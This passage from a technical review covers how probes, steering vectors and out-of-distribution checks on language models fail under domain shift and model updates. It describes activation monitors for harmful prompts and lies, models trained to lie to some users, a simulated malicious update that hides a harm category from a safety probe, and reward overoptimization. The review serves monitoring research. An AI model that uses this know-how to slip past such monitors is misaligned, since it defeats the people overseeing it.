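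Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explained why the relation with AUROC is so close to a straight line. Let *s* be the gap between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the typical spread within a class. If the classes are equally common and their scores follow bell curves, then

AUROC = Φ(*s*/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new domain's own probe separates the classes almost perfectly, the similarity is close to

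*s*/√(4 + *s*²)

At *s* = 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the similarity is 0.45. At *s* = 2, the AUROC is 0.92 and the similarity is 0.71. Both curves flatten in a similar way as *s* grows, so the relationship between them is nearly linear. Over most of the range, the AUROC is roughly 0.5 plus 0.58 times the similarity.

The follow-up confirmed the pattern on three models and 24 datasets, including gender classification and general language tasks, with an *R*² above 0.93 in every condition. However, the *R*² fell to 0.79 for difference-of-averages probes like the trivia direction. In simulations, the relation weakened when one class was rare, as attacks are in ordinary traffic.

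Despite the very high *R*², this measure can't be used as a domain check on live inputs. Computing *w*_B requires labelled examples from the new domain, and anyone who has those can measure the existing probe's AUROC directly. The measure also gives one number for a whole dataset, so it can't separate a safe prompt from an unsafe one. It is mainly useful for explaining failures, because it shows that a probe transfers when it ranks the new inputs much as the right probe would, even if the two probes' weights look quite different.

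The covariance can be estimated without labels, and Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest finding the new direction without them too. One method is contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. If that worked, an operator could test a batch of unlabelled prompts from a new source. A cruder option is to train truth probes on several domains and check whether their scores on new inputs agree, much as chemists compare predictions from several copies of a model. Disagreement would be a reason for caution, but agreement would be weaker evidence that the scores are right, since the definitional, empirical and fictional truth probes could all miss the same sycophantic lie.

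### Widening the domain

Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all their domains together, and it performed well on each, including the two kinds of lie that the other probes missed. A general truth direction therefore exists, but training on one domain doesn't reliably find it. The researchers still warn that a broadly trained probe could miss a new type of deception. David and colleagues' held-out results support this warning, since training a probe on 28 datasets did not ensure that it would work on the 29th.

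A direction that detects truth across many domains may still steer poorly. On Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues steered along general and domain-specific truth directions and measured the change in the log-probability gap between right and wrong answers to factual questions. The domain-specific directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. These effects are small, but they mean that a developer can't assume a steering vector is valid wherever a probe using the same direction is.

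Using labels from the new domain is the most dependable way to extend a probe, and a few may be enough. In *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) combine probes from several earlier domains with one trained on the new domain. Their method, AdaST, uses held-out parts of the new data to learn how much weight each probe should get, so that the new probe isn't favoured for having seen the answers. With 25 labelled questions, it improved AUROC for detecting hallucinations by 6.8%. Those 25 questions require more than 25 labels, because the method uses several paraphrases of each question and needs a label for every response.

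Yoo and Skapars tested a method that needs no labels from the new domain. They showed a language model the role-play examples at both extremes of each principal component and asked it to rate how well the contrast would generalise. Restricting the probe to the 19 highest-rated components raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset. The gain was smallest on sandbagging, the least familiar dataset, where the score rose only from 0.606 to 0.662.

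Google had labelled long prompts, and training an attention probe on them cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.9% to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling-window probe came close to that miss rate without any long training data, because Kramár and colleagues knew which shift to expect and designed the probe around it. An operator who doesn't know which shift to expect can at least use a domain check to choose which inputs to label first, then measure the probe's accuracy on them before relying on it for similar inputs.

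## What changes when the model is fine-tuned or updated?

To switch off a fine-tune for a single input, an operator has to send that input to the original model. This is easy with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. If the operator keeps the adapter separate, one server can run the model with or without it. The operator then needs a check to decide which version should answer each input.

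### Comparing the tuned model with the original

Distance checks work here too, with the fine-tuning examples as the fitting data. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, found that a simple cosine distance detected unfamiliar inputs better than the other detectors they tested on large language models.

A fine-tune also makes another check possible, because the developer has two models that each assign a probability to any text. Fine-tuning mostly raises the probability of texts like the fine-tuning data. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, therefore score a text *x* by the ratio

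*S*(*x*) = *p*(original model)(*x*) / *p*(tuned model)(*x*)

If the base model gives a text a much higher probability than the fine-tuned model does, the text is probably unlike the fine-tuning data. In one experiment, researchers tuned Llama 2 7B on newsgroup posts and used short film-review sentences as the unfamiliar texts. The ratio of the two probabilities detected these with an AUROC of 1.000. One model's probability alone gave 0.008, because short texts have higher probabilities whatever they are about. The ratio largely cancels the effect of length.

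Smaller shifts were harder to detect. On a set of requests to a virtual assistant, the ratio scored 0.917, while a Mahalanobis method that used the labels of 150 request types scored 0.982.

The ratio often failed on questions, which are short and carry little information. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues therefore also had the tuned model answer each question and computed the ratio on the answer, either alone or conditioned on the question. The table shows the AUROC for two tuned versions of Llama 2 on three sets of unfamiliar questions.

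| Tuned for | Unfamiliar questions | Question | Answer alone | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Math | BoolQ | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Math | PIQA | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Law | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Law | BoolQ | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Law | PIQA | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Only the answer-alone ratio stayed above 0.5 throughout, but for the math model it was weak on two of the three sets. The answer-given-question ratio was best for the math model but worse than guessing for the law model. A developer would need to test the ratios on some unfamiliar questions to find out which one works.

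The researchers suggest using the ratio to choose which model answers each question. Their experiments measured detection, so they don't show whether this would improve the answers. The method would be slow, because the tuned model has to finish an answer before the operator can decide whether to discard it.

### Leverage on a reward model's features

A reward model is a language model that developers fine-tune to score responses, using pairs in which people have marked the better response. Developers then train another model, the policy, to write responses that score highly. The policy learns to write responses that deserve a high score, but also responses that the reward model scores too highly. As the policy's training continues, the reward model's inputs therefore become less like the data it was fitted to.

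The reward is usually a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer's activation *e*. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure its uncertainty as

*U* = *b*√(*e*ᵀ*M*⁻¹*e*), where *M* = *c*I + sum of *ee*ᵀ over the training responses

Apart from the constant *b*, this is the square root of leverage with a ridge term *c*. The developer inverts *M* only once, so checking each response takes little compute.

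To measure the reward model's errors, the researchers used a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on its labels. During policy training, *U* generally rose as the gap between the two models' rewards grew. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well than *U* did, especially on a summarisation task.

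Zhang, Ton and colleagues also used *U* to lower the rewards of uncertain responses. GPT-4 and human judges preferred the resulting summaries in 50% of comparisons with ordinary training, and preferred the ordinary summaries in 30%. Their full method, AdvPO, is less pessimistic because it considers the worst case for the average response instead of for each response. It beat ordinary training 75% to 18%. But AdvPO also uses good reference responses, and it won by only 55% to 39% when ordinary training used the same references.

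The size of the penalty matters too. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value for it. If the uncertainty about a reward follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the policy should receive

reward = μ − σ²/2β

where β is the strength of the separate penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. With μ = 3 and β = 0.25, the reward is 2.5 at σ = 0.5 and 1 at σ = 1. The formula requires σ to be accurate, and leverage gives it only up to a constant that the developer has to estimate. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several ways of estimating reward uncertainty, found that the best one depends on the case.

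### VALID and its guarantee

Both of these checks score inputs without guaranteeing anything about the model's output. VALID, which Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, does offer a guarantee. It uses the main model *L* and a small guide model *G*, which the developer trains from scratch on in-domain text only:

1. *L* writes a response *y* to the prompt *x*.
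2. VALID accepts *y* if log₂[*L*(*y* | *x*)/*G*(*y*)] ≤ *kN*, where *N* is the number of tokens in *y* and *k* is a limit set by the developer.
3. If VALID rejects *y*, *L* tries again, up to *T* times in total, after which the system declines to answer.

A response can pass step 2 only if *L* gives it a probability of at most 2^(*kN*)*G*(*y*). With *T* attempts, the probability that the system outputs *y* is therefore at most

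2^(*kN*) × *T* × *G*(*y*)

This bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so it holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks. For a 20-token response with *k* = 3 and *T* = 1, if *G* gives each token a probability of 1/64, the bound is 2⁶⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸. If *G* gives each token a probability of 1/4, the bound is above 1 and so doesn't restrict the response, which is what the developer wants for in-domain text.

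Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, with Llama-3-8B as the main model and a 184-million-parameter guide. The setting that best separated medical from off-topic responses rejected 99% of off-topic responses and 1% of medical ones. A stronger guarantee, with the bound below 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic response in the test set, required rejecting about 15% of the medical responses. The system's score on a medical benchmark, which counted a correct answer only if VALID accepted it, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. At a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, it fell to 47.7%.

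The certificate limits the probability of each response separately. With a bound of 10⁻⁹, a system that answers ten requests a second would produce a particular response less than once a year on average. But a model can word off-topic advice in an enormous number of ways, and adding up the bounds for all of them is impractical, so the certificate doesn't limit how often the system goes off topic. The developer also computes the bound for only a finite set of off-topic responses, which may not include the worst one.

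The certificate also doesn't cover whether an answer is right. The guide model is weak and may not distinguish a correct medical statement from a similar one with the opposite meaning. It doesn't receive the prompt, either. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that could answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower, because the same words are a normal answer about tax returns.

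### Effects far beyond the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning on unsafe examples from one narrow task can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, models fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful answers that had nothing to do with programming.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) repeated this with Qwen3.5-27B in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They also ran the tuned and original models on the same coding prompts and added the average difference in their activations to the original model as a steering vector. On two safety benchmarks, the original model gave almost no harmful answers without the vector, but with it gave harmful answers in all 16 categories, including disinformation and illegal goods. Vectors from models tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also increased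 harmful answers. The benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so these results mainly show that the model refused less often, not that it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions.

Similarity to the fine-tuning data therefore helps identify the inputs on which a developer has probably tested a fine-tune, but not all the inputs on which the fine-tune has changed the model's behavior. A distance check on the insecure-code fine-tune would correctly flag a question about illegal goods as unfamiliar, but this helps only if the original model then answers the question.

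The shift can appear on almost any text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 narrowly tuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of random web pages. The average difference in activations was enough to reveal what the tuning data were about. With more of that difference added, a model tuned on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke with an advertisement for high-growth stocks. Removing the difference made the models worse on their tuning data but better on unrelated text, so it was affecting their behaviour.

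Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, but in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning needs no labels, so a developer can do it before release. A large shift on random text would be a reason to test the fine-tune well outside its intended domain.

### When the model changes under a probe

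Fine-tuning a model also affects any probe that reads it. The probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one model version, so its valid domain depends on that version.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and refusal. Duan then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes on the same prompts. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1–3% of the 840 tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA or its variants lowered it by that much in 43–54% of the 1,680 tests. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for privacy probes and 8% for refusal probes.

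The information usually survived the update, since probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. Recovering half the lost AUROC counted as a repair, which is a lenient standard, but the privacy probes returned almost exactly to their original level.

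### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

A probe can keep its AUROC after an update and still become much less useful, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update multiplies every score by 1.2 and adds 0.5, the ranking of prompts stays the same, and so does the AUROC, but the threshold now flags 6.4% of harmless prompts.

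Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this problem in 16 public model updates and tested two of them on a second dataset, making 18 cases. In each case, they set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts before the update. After the update, the false-positive rate had at least doubled in ten cases and at least halved in one, but AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

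| Update | False-positive rate after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the last row, the probe missed far more harmful prompts, which is more dangerous and harder to notice because users don't complain when a harmful prompt isn't flagged.

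Eight of the ten large increases came from a group of nine cases, most of which involved fine-tuning a base model into a chat model. Shire and Kim gave the chat models in this group plain text without their usual chat formatting, which may have contributed to the increases. The type of fine-tuning also seems to matter. After 25 training steps on safety data, the false-positive rate for one Mistral model reached 21 times its target at the worst layer, compared with 1.6 times after training on general instruction data. These results come from one training run per dataset.

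It is unclear why Duan found much larger losses of AUROC than Shire and Kim did, but the choice of layers and tokens may have contributed. Duan tested six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim chose the best layer for each original model. Their probes lost more AUROC at other layers. Duan's probes read only the last token, while Shire and Kim's averaged over tokens. Last-token probes also lost more accuracy when Stacey and colleagues changed the training data and kept the model fixed.

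An operator can detect a moved threshold without new labels by keeping the harmless prompts that originally set it. Shire and Kim score these prompts with the old and new models and estimate the change in the false-positive rate as

[1 − Φ((*T* − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((*T* − μ₀)/σ₀)]

Here *T* is the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores before the update, μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They raise an alarm if the estimate is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Across many layers of the first group of models, this rule caught 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved and raised no alarm in 90% of the rest. A check for large drops in AUROC caught 2%. Counting how many stored prompts exceeded the threshold worked about as well as the formula.

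Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to within about 2% of its target. The stored prompts need protection from tampering, because replacing ten of them with high-scoring harmful prompts reduced the share of harmful prompts caught to at most 1.7%. Harmless prompts also can't show whether the probe has stopped detecting harmful ones. In a simulated attack, a malicious update hid one category of harm from the probe without triggering either check, and only labelled harmful prompts exposed it.

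An operator who repairs a probe by mapping the new activations to the old ones should still measure its false-positive rate. With one kind of map, the rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, and with another it was off by that much in 13 of 27.

A domain check goes out of date for the same reason. Its stored mean, covariance and neighbours describe the old model's activations, so an update could make ordinary trivia questions look unfamiliar. Running the fitting data and the reference set through the new model and recomputing everything fixes this, and it takes no labels.

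### Coordinates that carry over between models

A developer can also design a probe so that it depends less on one model's activations. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by its angles to a fixed set of examples, which they call anchors:

*R*(*x*) = [θ(*g*(*x*), *g*(*a*₁)), …, θ(*g*(*x*), *g*(*a*ₖ))]

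Here *g* joins the activations from all layers into one long vector, θ is the angle between two such vectors, and *a*₁ to *a*ₖ are the anchors. With 300 anchors, the result is 300 numbers for a model of any size. To move a probe to a new model, the developer runs the anchors through that model once, without labels.

The researchers trained anchored probes on some models and applied them unchanged to others. On average, these probes kept 85% to 99% of their AUROC above chance, depending on the task. Ordinary probes did no better than chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though the two models' activations have the same number of dimensions. In tests on two Qwen models, the anchored probes also held up better than ordinary ones after fine-tuning and quantization.

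Some probes failed completely when transferred to another model. A probe trained on other models to predict whether a math solution would be correct scored only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while one trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored about 0.785. The information was present in the model, but the transferred rule didn't fit it. An operator therefore needs at least a few labels from the new model before relying on a transferred probe. The threshold also needs checking, as it does after an update.

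The angle between an input and its nearest anchor also provides a simple domain check. When Bakker and Louizos moved a safety probe to both a new model and a new dataset, it scored 0.651 going from curated prompts to real conversations and 0.796 in the other direction. The real conversations were further from their nearest anchors than the curated prompts were, which suggests that the anchors covered them poorly. The probe has already calculated these angles, so the check needs almost no extra computation, but nobody has shown that it can predict which individual scores are wrong.

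## Why can an input look familiar and still be outside the domain?

A domain check measures whether an input is familiar, but an input belongs to the domain only if the intervention works on it. That makes four cases, shown here for the trivia direction:

| | Intervention works | Intervention fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary trivia question | A trivia question whose answer has changed since the fitting |
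| Unfamiliar input | A bare sum | A math word problem |

A good distance measure correctly accepts the ordinary trivia question and rejects the word problem. But it also wrongly accepts the question with the changed answer, and it may wrongly reject the sum.

### Small changes with large effects

In concept shift, the right answers change while the distribution of questions stays the same. Any domain check that uses only inputs, such as leverage, density or nearest neighbours, then gives the new inputs the same distribution of scores as the old ones. A threshold that accepts 95% of the old inputs also accepts 95% of the new ones, and the score's AUROC for telling them apart is exactly 0.5.

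Chemists see a milder version of this problem in activity cliffs, which are pairs of molecules with very similar structures and very different activity. *Exploring QSAR models for activity-cliff prediction* gives the example of two molecules that block factor Xa, a protein involved in blood clotting. They differ by one hydroxyl group (an oxygen atom and a hydrogen atom), and the molecule that has it is almost a thousand times as potent. If the weaker molecule is in the training set, a similarity check will probably accept the stronger one, and the model will probably predict that it is weak too.

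More sophisticated models don't seem to solve this. Van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, tested 24 machine-learning methods on data for 30 biological targets, and all of them struggled with activity cliffs.

Text can also look the same when the behavior behind it differs. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) examined cases where a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct lied by replying "I do not know the answer." in 78 cases where it did know, and gave exactly the same reply honestly in 112 cases where it didn't.

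On the full set of these questions, an existing lie probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Al Zami and colleagues also built directions from a model's role-play of honest and deceptive characters, but these mainly tracked whether a reply was worded as a denial. At Llama's middle layer, they separated lies from identically worded honest denials no better than random directions can by chance. Another direction, built by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, separated these replies on two of four models, and narrowly on a third.

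### When two labels always agree

An AUROC of 0.12 suggests that the probe learned something that accompanied lying in its training data and accompanies honesty in the new data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game that isolates this kind of confusion. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell allies the true bit and rivals the opposite. If the secret bit is 1, the labels are:

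| | User is an ally | User is a rival |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the game prescribes | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a developer has only ally prompts. The true bit and the prescribed answer are then the same on every example, so training a probe for one gives exactly the same weights as training it for the other. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival prompts the two labels are always opposites, so

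AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes fitted on ally prompts averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival prompts, which means 0.994 for the answer the model was trained to give.

This result shows why no score computed from inputs can reveal the failure. Suppose two developers use the same probe, one to detect the truth and the other to predict the prescribed answer. On rival prompts, where the truth and the prescribed answer differ, the probe is useless to the first developer and nearly perfect for the second. Both have the same fitting prompts, activations and weights, so any domain check gives them the same result on a rival prompt, and that result is wrong for one of them. Adding the probe's confidence to the check doesn't help, because it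 is also the same for both. To detect the failure, they need labelled rival prompts.

Accuracy on held-out ally prompts doesn't reveal the problem either. In another experiment, Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, using several wordings of the instruction, and tested two probes on rival prompts with one of those wordings. The first probe was fitted on ally prompts with the same wording, and the second on ally prompts with a different wording. Both classified every held-out ally prompt correctly, but on the rival prompts the first scored 0.080 and the second scored 0.986. A distance check would probably have selected the probe that failed, because its fitting prompts were more like the test prompts.

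Aliasing makes a reversal possible but doesn't guarantee one. Two of the trained models gave every rival the same answer, whatever the bit was, and on those models the probes fitted on allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth.

The remedy is to include examples on which the competing labels disagree when fitting the probe. Probes that Jayabahu fitted on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 at the final layer. But they had about twice as many examples, including labelled rival prompts, which a developer may lack for a model that nobody has yet caught lying. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. The direction fitted on both groups, although a better probe, was a worse steering vector in one test. When the bit was 1, steering along it moved the share of truthful answers to rivals only between 37% and 52%, compared with 16% to 93%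 for the ally-fitted direction.

Other failures on familiar inputs are easier to catch. Guérin and colleagues improved image monitors by leaving misclassified training images out of the monitors' fitting data. A developer could likewise drop the fitting questions that a steering vector pushed the wrong way, and measure distance only from the questions it helped. This might catch failures that cluster in activation space, but not aliasing, because an aliased probe may get every fitting example right.

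### Novelty that a probe ignores

Moving an activation at right angles to a linear probe's weights *w* doesn't change the probe's score. A 4,096-dimensional space has 4,095 independent directions like this. Suppose a prompt in another language moves the activation six standard deviations along one of them. If that direction is also one of the principal components used in the check, *D*² rises by 36, enough to exceed most limits, while the probe's output stays the same. If the language doesn't affect the property being probed, the output is still right.

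Changing the format can be just as harmless. In a harder version of Jayabahu's game, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe fitted on two prompt templates scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on two others from layer 28 onwards, although all four required the same kind of comparison.

A check that ignores every direction at right angles to *w* depends only on the probe's own score, so it doesn't solve the problem. Knowing which directions are safe to ignore is even harder for steering vectors, because later layers can respond to any part of the activation.

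### Why far shifts are easier to detect

Most evidence on OOD detection comes from image classifiers, and most of the unfamiliar images in these tests show classes that the classifier never learned. Guérin and colleagues point out that a classifier can't correctly classify an image when it has no label for the image's class. A detector therefore isn't penalized for rejecting these images. On users' prompts, the same detector could reject many unfamiliar inputs on which steering would have worked.

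Even on these favourable terms, Mahalanobis distance has a mixed record. *MahaVar* (2026) reports that it had an average AUROC of 0.60 on two near datasets and 0.70 on four far ones. An improved version, Mahalanobis++, averaged 0.80 and 0.84. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the original method also accepted 91% of unfamiliar ones, and Mahalanobis++ accepted 70%.

Nearest-neighbour distance did much better than Mahalanobis distance in Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, nearest-neighbour distance averaged 0.850 over four unfamiliar datasets, and Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.555. Both methods did well on close-up textures, which look little like ordinary photographs. On two sets of scenes, nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.807 and 0.758, while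 Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance.

Zöngür and colleagues found that near and far shifts show up in different parts of the activation. Their method, ActSub, applies singular value decomposition to the weights of the classifier's last layer to rank directions in activation space by how strongly they affect the class scores. They call the strongest directions "decisive" and the rest "insignificant", and set the boundary where the two parts of a typical activation have about the same length.

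The table shows how well each part detected unfamiliar images when Zöngür and colleagues scored each image by its average cosine similarity to the most similar training images.

| Part of the activation | AUROC, near shifts | AUROC, far shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 0.702 | 0.763 |
| Whole activation | 0.718 | 0.878 |
| Insignificant | 0.675 | 0.927 |

They suggest that training pushes all activations, including those of unfamiliar images, towards the directions that separate the known classes. The insignificant directions are not subject to this pressure, so they keep more information about what is unusual in an image. These directions are not the same as the low-variance ones. When they used the residual from principal components instead of the insignificant part, the score on far shifts fell to 0.716.

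For near shifts, ActSub rescales the decisive part and computes a score from the resulting class scores. That score alone reached 0.849 on near shifts. The two scores combined reached 0.842 on near shifts and 0.970 on far ones, compared with 0.814 and 0.965 for the best earlier method in the comparison.

A linear probe with one output has only one decisive direction, *w*. Its developer could copy the far-shift part of ActSub by measuring similarity in all the other directions. The near-shift part would add little, because a score based on *w* alone is the probe's own confidence. Zöngür and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so it's unclear how much of this carries over to language models.

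### Can a detector learn from familiar data alone?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when a detector can approach the best possible performance if it has plenty of familiar examples but no unfamiliar ones. Suppose a share α of incoming inputs is unfamiliar. If a detection rule *h* errs on a share *R*(in) of familiar inputs and *R*(out) of unfamiliar ones, its overall error is

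*R*(*h*) = (1 − α)*R*(in) + α*R*(out)

They proved that detection is learnable only if the lowest possible *R* equals (1 − α) times the lowest possible *R*(in) plus α times the lowest possible *R*(out). In other words, a single rule has to do as well on each kind of input as any rule could.

This condition fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose 20% of each fall in a shared region where nothing distinguishes them. Accepting everything makes *R*(in) zero, and rejecting everything makes *R*(out) zero, so the condition holds only if some single rule makes no errors. But a rule that accepts the shared region has an error of at least 0.2α, and one that rejects it has an error of at least 0.2(1 − α). Which is better depends on α, and the familiar examples contain no information about α.

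Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, and concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar limits for AUROC, which doesn't depend on choosing a threshold, so a poor choice of threshold can't explain them. Their theory does allow detection to succeed in some cases, such as when images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both subject and style.

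Garov and Chaudhuri's *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by relaxing the definition of learnability, so that the number of examples a detector needs can vary from case to case. Detection is then learnable if a gap wider than some known distance τ separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The detector uses a nearest-neighbour check, accepting any input within τ of an example it was fitted on. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all familiar ones. Without a minimum gap, detection can be impossible even if the two kinds of input never overlap.

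The number of examples needed can be very large. If familiar inputs evenly fill a ten-dimensional ball with a diameter of 8τ, each example covers at most one part in 4¹⁰ of it, so covering most of the ball takes around a million examples. A developer's 400 trivia questions would be enough only if their activations occupied a much smaller region. The developer also can't measure the gap without some of the unfamiliar inputs.

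### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution, and that better scoring rules can't fix this. Distance measures whether an input's features are unusual, and confidence measures whether a classifier is unsure which known class to choose.

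One way distance can fail is that the features don't contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had no reason to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Mahalanobis distance then detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

In other cases the features contain the difference, but irrelevant features obscure it. Li and colleagues used unfamiliar images to choose the best number of principal components, which raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the components that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset worked worse for others, so a developer who doesn't know what users will send can't choose them this way.

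Modelling the familiar data more accurately doesn't necessarily make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. In one example, familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, both with a spread of 1. The correct density for the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A wrong density, centred far to the left, ranks inputs by how far right they are and gives 0.921. It does better only because the unfamiliar inputs happen to be on the right.

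The same thing happened with real image features. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with a spherical one. Detection improved at every step, even though the fit to familiar images got worse. A developer should therefore choose the amount of shrinkage by testing detection rather than by how well the covariance fits the trivia questions.

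Li and colleagues also tested the usual fixes:

- Combining distance with confidence helped on some datasets but not consistently.
- Training the classifier to be unsure on a set of outliers improved detection of most new classes, but cost more than 10% in accuracy on altered versions of familiar images.
- Adding an "unfamiliar" class worked only when the training examples for that class resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later.
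- Using a larger model helped slowly. On a hard near-shift test, indistinguishable features still accounted for more than 5% of error in a very large model trained on internet-scale data.

Direct replies to the paper are hard to find, but parts of its argument seem weaker for language models. A classifier trained on three kinds of picture learns few features, whereas a language model's training favours representing the difference between trivia and arithmetic, so the missing-feature objection probably matters less for activations. The irrelevant-feature objection may matter more, because activations have thousands of dimensions and there is no obvious way to choose among them. Garov and Chaudhuri partly defend current detectors, suggesting that they may work in practice because real data are better behaved than the worst cases in the theory.

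Operators also probably don't need to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, which is the question Li and colleagues prefer. In one experiment, they trained BART, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 95% of examples from SNLI, a different dataset for the same task. Li and colleagues count this as a failure because SNLI is a different distribution. But if BART judged the SNLI examples correctly, an operator would want to accept them.

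### Anomaly detectors on "quirky" models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested such detectors on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned the models on modified versions of the datasets from Mallen and colleagues to answer correctly for "Alice" and follow a faulty rule for "Bob". As in Jayabahu's game, a small change to the prompt changes the kind of answer the model gives.

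A detector could succeed on the original datasets just by recognising the name "Alice", so Johnston and colleagues used 16 Alice-like names and 16 of the other kind. They fitted the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. With a Mahalanobis check on Mistral, the extra names made detection harder on most tasks and easier on only one.

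Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, but results varied greatly between tasks. The table shows averages over all the detectors.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

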